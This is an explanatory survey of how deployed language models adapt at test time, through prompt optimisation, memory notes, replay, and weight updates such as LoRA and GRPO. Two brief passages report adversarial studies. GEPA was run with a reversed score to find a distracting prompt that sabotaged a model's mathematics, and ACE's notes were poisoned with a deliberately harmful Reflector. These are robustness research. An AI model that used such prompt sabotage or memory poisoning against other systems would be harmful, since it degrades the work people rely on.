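# Adapting a language model at test time by its prompt, its weights, or both

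## What can change in a language model after it is deployed

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it gives high probability to the text that comes next in a very large corpus. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Once it is deployed, people use it for work that the training could not cover in detail, such as querying one company's database, editing one code repository, or interpreting one person's half-explained request. The model usually does this work with the same weights it had at release. Test-time adaptation refers to methods that make a model better at its current task while it is in use. Some of these methods change the text that the model reads, some change its weights, and a growing number do both.

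### Two routes for experience

Write x for the task, y for the answer, c for the context (everything else the model reads before it answers: instructions, examples, past attempts, feedback) and θ for the weights. The model is then a probability distribution over answers, π_θ(y | c, x): the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y after reading c and x. It produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so this probability is a product of smaller ones:

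π_θ(y | c, x) = π_θ(y₁ | c, x) · π_θ(y₂ | c, x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | c, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that, if the architecture stays fixed, experience can alter later behaviour only through c or θ, because nothing else in the formula can change. Suppose a coding agent (a language model that runs commands in a loop) found out yesterday that a project's tests run only from one directory. It can use that fact today only if its context includes it or a change in its weights has made the right command more probable.

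Text added to the context can be used on the next task and leaves the weights unchanged, but it takes up room in a limited window that old and new experience must share, and the model has to process it again for each answer. Updating the weights takes up no room in the window, but it requires a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

A deployed model runs inside what engineers call a harness, the code that manages its context, tools, errors and stopping. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the harness into memory, skills and protocols, and treat it as a second place where capability can be stored, alongside the weights. In the formula, most of the harness is a way of choosing c, since a note in a memory store affects the model only when a program copies it into the context. But a harness can also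 sample sixteen answers and return the most common one, which improves the system's output without changing π_θ. *Sensi*, a paper on game-playing agents, classifies such extra computation separately from learning. Hou and colleagues distinguish the two by persistence, since search and voting may improve one answer but usually leave the system unchanged after the query.

### Learning from the context

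Prompting as a general way to use a model goes back to GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) gave the model an instruction in plain English, sometimes with solved examples, and let it continue the text. They called the setting zero-shot with no examples, one-shot with one, and few-shot with as many as would fit into a window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. The weights never changed. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 64.3% with the instruction alone to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. A 2019 model had also taken its tasks as text, but it performed so far below models trained in the ordinary way that Brown and colleagues did not consider the approach practical as it stood.

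This is in-context learning, though it is still an open question whether the model really learns. Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term to cover both the possibility that the model picks up a new task from the examples and the possibility that it recognises a task it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards the second view and describes in-context learning as a way to activate what pre-training put into the weights, but it also lists accounts in which the model performs something like Bayesian inference or gradient descent as it reads. The answer matters in practice because, if context can only activate what is already in the weights, no wording of c will bring out a skill that θ does not hold.

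Since 2020, context windows have grown, and people put more kinds of things in them. Mirtaheri and colleagues include an agent's earlier attempts in full, with the environment's responses and the final verdict, and reserve 75,776 tokens for them, which is 37 times GPT-3's entire context window.

### Changing the weights by a gradient step

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. For text the usual loss is −log π_θ(y | c, x), which falls as the right continuation becomes more probable. The gradient ∇L gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. A gradient step moves all weights a short way in the opposite direction:

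θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and its slope is −0.5. One step with η = 1 moves w to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. In a real model, a step changes billions of weights at once, and raising one probability also shifts others that nobody checked.

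Taking gradient steps after training is older than prompting. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Mikolov and colleagues with proposing this for neural language models. The 2017 procedure cuts a long text into short segments. The model is scored on its predictions for one segment, takes one gradient step on that segment, and moves to the next, so every score is for text the model has not yet trained on. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this lowered the perplexity of the Krause group's stronger model from 66.1 to 44.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.) *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3.

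The name "test-time training" comes from computer vision. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts an image classifier to pictures unlike those in its training set. Because the test pictures have no labels, the method rotates each one by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. Ten gradient steps on this task adjust the layers that rotation prediction shares with classification, and the network then classifies the picture. On video frames from seven classes, average accuracy rose to 45.2%, compared with 42.4% for a network that had also trained on the rotation task but stayed fixed at test time.

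Even very small changes to the weights can improve a model's predictions. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, applied dynamic evaluation to current open models, updating only some of the matrices in the last quarter of the layers, once every 128 tokens. Over 98 books, the matrices of a 1.7-billion-weight model changed by about 0.19% of their size, and its prediction loss fell by 7%.

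### Adapters

Changing every weight of a large model for one user or one task would mean storing a full copy for each. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoid this by freezing the original weight matrix W₀ and training only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with the rank r far smaller than d and k. In the largest GPT-3 model, a square weight matrix 12,288 wide holds about 151 million numbers, and its correction at rank 4 holds 98,304. Training starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

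For GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models take about 354 gigabytes in this form, including the original model, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. An operator can keep one adapter per customer or project, swap adapters quickly, and undo what the model learned through an adapter by deleting a small file. Hu and colleagues note that once an adapter is merged into W₀ for speed, it is awkward to process requests that need different adapters in one batch, which is a drawback for a busy service.

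### Learning from scored attempts

A gradient step on text needs text worth imitating. In much practical work there is no such text, only a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning can train a model using that check. The most common variant in this field is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average.

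Take a group of four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean, which gives 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each of the three failures. The update then moves the weights along the average of

advantage × ∇ log π_θ(attempt | c, x)

over the group. It makes the successful attempt more probable and the failures less so, with three times as much force on the success as on any single failure. A clipping rule limits how much one batch of attempts can count. Mirtaheri and colleagues take four steps on each batch, and a successful attempt's token stops adding to the push once its probability has risen by 28%. Note also that c stands in the formula. When the attempts came from a model that had notes in its context, the update trains the model as it behaves with those notes.

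The original formula, given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the division distorts training because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this weight, in large groups, as 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a task with success rate p. The weight is 2 when half the attempts succeed, 2.3 when one in four succeeds and 4.1 when one in sixteen succeeds. Training has the same end point with or without the division, all tasks solved, but the division changes how much weight each task gets along the way. Mirtaheri and colleagues leave the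 division out, so their experiments use the plain advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

With either formula, a group that scores 0, 0, 0, 0 has advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Liu and colleagues say the same happens in ordinary training when a model never produces a correct attempt, because reinforcement learning then has no reward to work with. The problem is acute at test time because the tasks that need help are the ones the model fails. If the model has a success rate of 2%, a group of sixteen attempts contains no success 72% of the time. Where the task allows it, partial credit reduces the problem, for instance by rewarding the fraction of tests that an answer passes.

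### How long a change lasts

The shortest-lived changes last for a single input. Saka resets the weights at the start of every document. The standard version of Sun and colleagues' method discards the update after each picture. Their online version keeps its updates from one picture to the next, and it did even better when the pictures shared the same kind of damage or changed slowly.

A change can also last for only one conversation. The user has some goal throughout, and the model may need several turns to infer it. What the model gathers early is therefore useful later in the conversation, but of little use to anyone else.

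The longest span is a stream of tasks in one environment, with state that accumulates. Mirtaheri and colleagues built four streams of 21 to 44 tasks each, including one of bug reports for a single software library and one of faulty queries to a single database. The adapter stays in place throughout each stream. They score each task on its first batch of attempts, before the agent has learned anything from it, so a rising score means earlier tasks helped with later ones.

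*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts methods by how long their changes last. A revised answer is gone when the episode ends, weight updates last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. This seems a fair description of common practice, but either prompts or weights can hold a change for any length of time. The adapters of Mirtaheri and colleagues outlast every session in the stream. *Sensi* (2026) describes an agent whose frozen model gets its lessons from a database at each turn, over hundreds of turns, while an example in an ordinary prompt is gone after one answer. How long a change lasts does affect how much computation it justifies. Eight gradient steps are hard to justify for one answer but may be worthwhile if forty later tasks benefit, although a lasting mistake can also spoil forty tasks.

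### What a deployed model can learn from

A deployed model rarely receives correct answers, so every method needs something else to learn from. The easiest substitute to obtain is the input text itself, which is always available. Dynamic evaluation trains on this text directly, and the rotation task of Sun and colleagues applies the same idea to images. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar methods, such as training on passages that resemble the input. The input carries information about vocabulary, style and subject, but not about whether the model's answer was right.

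Agreement among a model's own answers is a rough signal of correctness. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers the same question many times, and answers that match the majority are rewarded as correct. This works as long as the majority tends to be right. If nine of sixteen attempts share the same mistake, the update makes that mistake more probable. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning* cautions that TTRL results are typically measured after the model has updated its weights on all the test questions, whereas a person asking a question wants the answer on the first pass.

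A verifier is a program that scores an answer, for example by running tests or comparing it with a known solution. Chen and colleagues reserve the word for checks with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and call learned or prompted evaluators judges. They rank the available signals from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. Everyday verifiers are not fully sound. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, one database task required a count of loans in two groups but did not specify the order of the rows. None of 64 attempts under four methods passed, and in the attempts that the paper traces, the grader rejected the answers because of their row order. A score of zero can therefore result from an unclear request as well as from a lack of ability.

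Hou and colleagues count shifting user requirements among the things a model faces only after deployment. Users know best what they want, so their reactions are valuable. A user may correct the model, rephrase the request, complain, or say nothing and ask the next question. These reactions are also the hardest signal to use. A user who writes "No, shorter" hasn't specified how much shorter the answer should be. GRPO also needs several scored attempts at the same task, but a user normally sees one answer and comments on it at most once.

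A model can adapt to the same signal through its context or its weights. For example, a failed test can be added to the context as an error message or serve as a reward of zero in a weight update. The combined methods of Mirtaheri and colleagues use the same attempts to change both.

### Three meanings of "combining helps"

A statement that joint adaptation works, meaning a change to both context and weights, can be any of three claims. It may mean that the combination beats the unadapted model. It may mean that the combination beats the better of the two single methods. Or it may mean that the two changes reinforce each other, so that together they gain more than the sum of their separate gains. To tell these apart one needs four scores from the same model on the same tasks: S₀ with neither change, S_c with the new context alone, S_w with the new weights alone, and S_cw with both. The interaction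 term is

I = S_cw − S_c − S_w + S₀

An equivalent form is (S_cw − S_c) − (S_w − S₀), which is the gain from training when the new context is present, minus the gain from training when it is absent. For an invented example, let the unadapted model solve 30% of its tasks, the model with better context 45%, and the model with trained weights 38%. The separate gains are 15 and 8 points, so simple addition would predict 53% for the combination. Here are three results it might have instead:

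| Score with both | Against neither | Against the better single method | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | +12 | −3 | −11 |
| 49% | +19 | +4 | −4 |
| 56% | +26 | +11 | +3 |

Joint adaptation improves on the base model in all three rows. In the top row, however, the user should have changed only the prompt. In the middle row, the gains from the two changes overlap, but the result is still useful, and an operator choosing a method would be right to choose joint adaptation if the extra resources it needs are acceptable. The two changes reinforce each other only in the bottom row.

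A positive interaction term doesn't guarantee a good combination either. If training alone had lowered the model's score to 20%, a combined score of 40% would give I = +5, but the combination would still score 5 points below the better context alone.

The interaction term also depends on the scale. Suppose the four scores are 40%, 80%, 75% and 95%. In percentage points the interaction is −20, because adding the two separate gains to the baseline predicts an impossible score of 115%. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the interaction is about 0.05, which is close to zero. A negative interaction in percentage points is therefore weak evidence of interference when scores are near the top of a benchmark.

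The interaction is also noisy because it combines the errors of four measurements. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues report average scores with standard errors between 0.3 and 2.1 points. They give every method the same tasks in the same order, which removes part of this noise, but an interaction of 2 or 3 points is still hard to distinguish from zero.

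A combined method uses as much compute as both single methods together, so it should be compared with the better single method given the same total. Mirtaheri and colleagues partly do this by giving the context-only agents as many attempts per task, 32, as the agents that also train with GRPO, but the latter also take eight gradient steps per task. Even with that extra compute, adding weight updates can lower performance. When they replaced GRPO with self-distillation, which trains the model to match its own predictions made with extra information in context, average success rose under two of their four ways of managing the context and fell under the other two.

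## How adaptation through the context works

If the weights θ stay fixed, adapting a model means finding a context c under which its answers score well. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y on task x, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The aim is to find the c that maximises

J(c) = average of r(x, y) over tasks x and answers y drawn from π_θ(y | c, x)

Gradient descent can tune a continuous prompt, which consists of numbers instead of words. It can't tune ordinary text in the same way, because wording can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Methods that adapt readable text have to try a new wording or a new entry and see how well the model performs with it. In most of these methods, a language model writes the new text, often the same model that performs the task.

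### Editing one prompt from criticism

The simplest version keeps a single prompt and edits it after failures. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) describes this in the terms of gradient descent, although it involves no calculus. One of its tests is Object Counting, whose questions list some things and ask how many are of a certain kind. Suppose a question mentions two cabbages, a drum and three carrots, and the model answers that there are six vegetables. After a comparison with the known answer shows that this is wrong, a second model, the critic, reads the exchange and writes that the answer mistakenly includes the drum. The critic then reads the prompt together with this criticism and writes how the prompt should change. A final call uses the old prompt and this feedback to produce a new prompt. This call takes the place of the subtraction in the gradient descent update,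 θ − η∇L(θ).

In the actual experiment, the initial prompt told the model to think step by step and finish with the answer in a fixed format. The optimised prompt told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the list, check that each item is relevant to the question, and then recheck the total. The test accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

Each of the experiment's twelve rounds combined the criticisms from three questions into one edit of the prompt. The procedure adopted the new prompt only if it was more accurate than the previous one on separate validation questions. The critic's explanation of a failure is only a guess, and this check keeps most wrong guesses out of the prompt.

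The gains were smaller on two other tests, from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. DSPy, an existing toolkit, reached the same scores on both by putting eight worked examples into the prompt, so the written instructions beat examples only on Object Counting. In all three tests the critic was GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one answering, and some of the gain may have come from its knowledge of how to do the tasks. That is fine for someone who wants a cheap model to perform better, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a model can improve its own prompt.

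TextGrad can also edit an answer instead of a prompt. This needs no training questions, but the edits to one answer don't help with other problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own answers three times, then took a majority vote over all the versions. Accuracy rose from 51% to 55%, though voting alone might account for part of the gain. On hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, where the critic could read the results of local tests, the completion rate rose from 23% to 36%.

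Editing a prompt that will serve many tasks usually takes labelled validation questions, which a deployed model rarely has. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a consistency check instead of labels to adapt a model that judges which of two answers is better. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and the judging instructions were revised only when the two verdicts contradicted each other. On one benchmark this raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.6%, compared with 73.0% for TextGrad, which had labelled data. On a second benchmark it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.6%, compared with 82.1% for TextGrad. Both methods processed about four times as much text as the unadapted judge.

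### A population of prompts

Keeping only one prompt has a cost. An edit may improve the average while removing an instruction that a few tasks depended on, and once the old prompt is gone, so is the instruction. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep a pool of prompts instead. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. The user supplies a system with one or more prompts, some training tasks, a scoring function and a limit on the number of attempts. The procedure sets aside part of the training tasks for comparing prompts and uses the rest for learning. It then repeats five steps:

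1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a few of the learning tasks and record the whole attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their output, the score, and any text the grader produced.
3. Give this record and the prompt to a language model, which works out what in the prompt led to success or failure and writes a revised version.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks and discard it if the average score has not gone up.
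5. Otherwise score it on every comparison task and add it to the pool.

When the attempts run out, the procedure returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison tasks. If a system has several prompts, such as one for searching and one for answering, the procedure revises them in turn, one per round.

The choice of parent in step 1 uses a Pareto frontier, which here means the prompts that achieve the best score on at least one task. Take three prompts and three comparison tasks, with invented scores:

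| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

A leads on tasks 1 and 2, and B leads on task 3, so the frontier consists of A and B. The procedure picks a parent at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each prompt leads, which gives A a chance of 2/3 and B a chance of 1/3. C has a better average than B but leads nowhere, so it has no chance of becoming a parent. (GEPA's rule is stricter than the textbook definition of a Pareto frontier. That definition would keep C, because neither A nor B does at least as well as C on all three tasks.)

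Suppose GEPA picks B in the next round and revises it into D, which scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. GEPA removes a prompt from the frontier when another prompt scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. D ties with B on task 3 and beats it on the other two, so B drops out and the frontier is A and D. D also has the best average so far, 0.80, although B had the worst average in the table and a search that always edited the prompt with the best average would have kept editing A.

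Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The frontier rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. In the search tree they show for always editing the best prompt, the first edit helped, but attempts to improve it further failed and used up the rest of the budget.

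Averaged over six tasks, GEPA raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9 and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. On five of the six tasks, it also beat training Qwen3 8B with GRPO. GEPA optimized the prompts on a training set before the test, so these results show the effect of preparing a prompt in advance, not of adapting during use.

The gains varied a lot between tasks. Qwen3 8B went from 42.3 to 62.3 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, but only from 36.9 to 38.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The starting prompts partly explain the large gains. For the second search in HotpotQA, the original prompt was a single line that named the input fields and the output field. The version GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini fills most of a page and tells the model to search for documents that the first search missed. For example,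 if the first document has the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A careful engineer would have included some of these instructions from the start, so the 20-point gain is partly due to how little the first prompt contained.

The prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points when used unchanged, which suggests that they mostly describe the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

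The search optimizes whatever score it is given. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to find prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics, GEPA found one that mixed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of an answer.

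### Error messages and reward numbers

Written criticism can include information that a reward discards. Suppose an agent writes a database query that refers to a column as loan_date, when the column is named date_issued. The database returns an error message naming the column it could not find. The grader gives this query a reward of 0, as it does a query with a missing bracket and one that runs but returns the wrong rows. An update based on the reward makes all three queries less probable but carries no information about the column. A model that reads the error message can look up the right name and write it into the context for the next attempt.

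The difference is easy to put into rough numbers. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, the average is far lower:

−0.02 · log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 · log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

An error message that identifies which of 200 equally likely names is wrong carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. When all the attempts in a group score 0, GRPO gets no training signal from them, but a critic can still read a different error message from each one.

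GEPA replaces the usual scoring function with one that returns both a number and text, such as a compiler error, a list of failed criteria, or a person's explanation of a rating. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning. The weight updates use only the reward, while the prompt updates also use the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the errors it ran into.

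An early experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows how much can depend on how a system uses error messages. GPT-4o wrote programs for an unusual AMD chip, each scored by the share of the chip's vector units it kept busy. An agent that read compiler errors and revised each program up to ten times averaged 4.3%. Giving the agent access to technical manuals raised the average to 16.3%. GEPA used the errors to find relevant passages in the manuals, and it wrote what it learned into a prompt so that lessons carried over from one program to the next. Its average was 30.5%. This was adaptation at test time because GEPA trained on the same tasks it had to solve.

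This information is lost in the reward, not in the weight update itself. Mirtaheri and colleagues use self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions it makes after reading a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed attempt. The text of the feedback can therefore affect the weights.

### Notes that grow with experience

A prompt optimiser looks for one good set of instructions. An agent that works in the same environment for weeks picks up many small facts, such as which interface returns its results in pages or which login must come first. A short general prompt has no room for them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that a model can lose most of its notes when it rewrites them as a whole. They ran an earlier method of this kind, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, where an agent writes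 code to operate simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

ACE updates its notes a few entries at a time and never rewrites them completely. The notes are a list of short entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped and how often it did harm. The model works on a task in three stages, with a different role in each. As the Generator, it attempts the task with the notes in its context and marks the entries that were useful or misleading. As the Reflector, it reads the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons from them. As the Curator, it turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries, which ordinary code merges into the list. The code also removes near-duplicates,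 which it finds by comparing numerical representations of the entries' meaning, and prunes the list when it becomes too long.

Most of ACE's benefit on AppWorld came from updating the notes entry by entry rather than rewriting them all. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, the average of two completion rates on the normal test tasks was 53.3% without notes, 56.9% when ACE rewrote all the notes, and 70.3% when it updated them entry by entry.

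With the harder tasks included, the unadapted agent scored 42.4%. Notes built beforehand from training tasks raised this to 59.4% when the solutions were provided and 57.2% when they were not. In the version closest to deployment, the agent went through the test tasks in order and learned from each one after attempting it. It scored 56.1% when it started with no notes and 59.5% when it started with notes from the training tasks. With the newer GPT-5.1, learning during the test raised the score on the normal tasks from 54.2% to 65.8%.

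On AppWorld the agent can see whether its code ran, so it can learn even without solutions. FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports with one of 139 categories, provides no such feedback. Learning during the test raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on FiNER from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector saw the correct labels, but lowered it to 67.3% when it did not. ACE has no equivalent of TextGrad's validation check, so a plausible but wrong lesson goes into the notes and stays until the counters or the pruning catch it. When Zhang and colleagues had a deliberately harmful Reflector write one update in five, accuracy on FiNER fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%, but with harmful advice at every step it fell to 66.7%, below the model without notes.

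Long notes also lengthen the model's input, which grew on AppWorld from about 172,000 tokens per task to 366,000. Because the notes stay the same from call to call, a provider can cache the computation for them. In a test with GPT-5.1, about 92% of the input tokens came from such a cache.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps an agent's notes outside the context and fetches only a few at a time. For each new task, a program finds the most similar past task and copies its notes into the agent's instructions. After the agent tries the task, the same model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It then writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The notes describe what worked if the attempt succeeded and what to avoid if it failed. The program adds them to the store and never deletes any.

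The main test was WebArena, 684 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Success rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini-2.5-flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini-2.5-pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, Gemini-2.5-flash improved from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini-2.5-pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. The agents also needed fewer steps. Notes from failed attempts contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with notes from successes only, and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures.

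The model did all of this without correct answers, and it often misjudged its own success. On the shopping tasks, its judgement agreed with the official grader 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that success rates were similar for accuracies from 70% to 90%. The wrong labels may have done so little damage because general advice, such as checking every page of an order history, is still good even if it came from a failed attempt.

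Several attempts at the same task can produce better notes than one. In an extension of the method, the agent makes five attempts at each task instead of one, and the model compares them to find what the good ones have in common. This raised Gemini-2.5-flash's score on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%.

### Replaying past attempts

The most direct way to use experience is to put old attempts into the context verbatim. This avoids relying on a model's summary, which could be wrong or leave out an important detail. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose this method, raw replay, because any gain must then come from the experience itself and not from the way it was condensed.

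Researchers disagree on how well replaying past attempts compares with notes. Ouyang and colleagues tested Synapse, which replays successful attempts, with the same retrieval as their own method. It raised Gemini-2.5-flash's score on WebArena only from 40.5% to 42.1%, and on SWE-Bench-Verified it left Gemini-2.5-pro slightly below the agent with no memory. They consider raw attempts too long and noisy to help much. Mirtaheri and colleagues point to a benchmark on which raw replay beat systems built specially for memory. One likely reason for the disagreement is that tasks resemble each other more closely in some benchmarks than in others, and the exact commands in an old attempt help most when the next task needs nearly the same ones.

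Replay requires a rule for which attempts to store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules on three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One agent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. All began with a small store of examples and retrieved the ones most similar to each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks they got right.

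| Attempts admitted to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that added every answer to their store did worse than agents that added none. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a stored output more closely when the stored task is more like the current one. An agent that retrieves a wrong answer tends to repeat it, and the repeated answer then enters the store as well. The driving agent also did worse when a language model approved the answers to be stored than when it used only its fixed examples, so a weak judge does more harm here than it did to ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank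 stores general notes, so its agent still has to work out its own answer instead of copying a stored one.

The last row of the table shows how much a reliable verifier helps, but the experiment judged answers by looking up the correct ones. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) also relies on known answers. In its method, the model first tries every question in a batch, and the solved ones then serve as examples for similar questions that are still unsolved. On the 198 hardest GPQA questions, at least one of eight attempts was correct for 85.9% of questions with a fixed prompt and 87.9% with similar questions as examples, a difference of four questions.

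Mirtaheri and colleagues compare two admission rules. Under "All", the best attempt of each round enters the context even if it failed. Under "Successful", at most one attempt per task enters, and only if it passed. "All" is less dangerous than Xiong's results suggest, because in the replays of Mirtaheri and colleagues the agent can see that an attempt failed, and often why. Xiong's stores hold a task and the agent's output with no verdict, so a wrong answer looks like a right one.

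Because the context has a size limit, the agent also needs a rule for what to do when it is full. Suppose there is room for three attempts and the agent has finished five tasks, each of which supplied one attempt. First-in-first-out (FIFO) eviction drops the oldest attempts, so the context holds those from tasks 3, 4 and 5. The "Prefix" rule stops admitting attempts once the next one doesn't fit, so the context holds those from tasks 1, 2 and 3 for the rest of the stream. FIFO keeps the context up to date but discards early lessons. With Prefix, the agent stops learning when the space runs out, but the text then stays the same, so a provider can reuse the stored computation for it.

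Neither rule depends on whether a stored attempt has helped the agent. Xiong and colleagues delete records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently, and records that were associated with poor results when retrieved. The second test catches attempts that were correct but make bad examples, which no check at admission can detect. Together with selective admission, deletion improved performance by an average of 10 points over a store that simply grows. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) also rates each stored attempt by how useful it has been as an example. It also compares whole collections of attempts and keeps the ones with which the agent performs best.

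## Where adaptation through the context stops working

The methods in the previous section all change c and leave θ fixed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that an agent that adapts only this way starts each session from the same frozen weights, so its ability without the notes never changes. The most such an agent can gain from better notes depends on what its weights can already do and on how well the model uses a long context.

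### The capability-ceiling argument

J(c) is a frozen model's average score with context c. The capability ceiling for a task is the best score that any context of practical length achieves:

J* = max J(c)

A frozen model can't score above J*, whatever its context contains, and a search for good contexts usually ends below J*. For some tasks J* is low, although the same architecture with different weights could do them well. On those tasks, only changing the weights can help.

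The opening premise is true almost by definition if the harness stays the same. Changing the harness, for example by voting over sixteen answers, can raise the score without a better context. The premise about search also has good support. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. This means that no method finds it quickly in every case unless P = NP. The proof concerns the worst case and relies on specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that ordinary prompts are hard to find.

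A search also judges prompts on a limited sample of tasks. Yu and colleagues show that a prompt's success carries over reliably to new tasks only if the sample is large compared with the prompt's length. For a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their formula requires nearly a million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new tasks is within 10 percentage points of the rate on the sample. Prompt optimisers work with far fewer examples, so the guarantee is very loose.

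The central claim is that some skills are out of reach of every practical context. A counting argument proves a weak version of it. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰ prompts of up to 10 tokens and 10³⁶ answers of 12 tokens. Under any one prompt, the probabilities of all these answers add up to at most 1, so over all the prompts they add up to at most about 10³⁰. At least one answer must therefore have a probability of no more than about one in a million under every prompt. But nearly all of the answers are gibberish, and a slightly longer prompt could contain the answer. The argument proves that short prompts are limited, but not that this limit hinders useful work.

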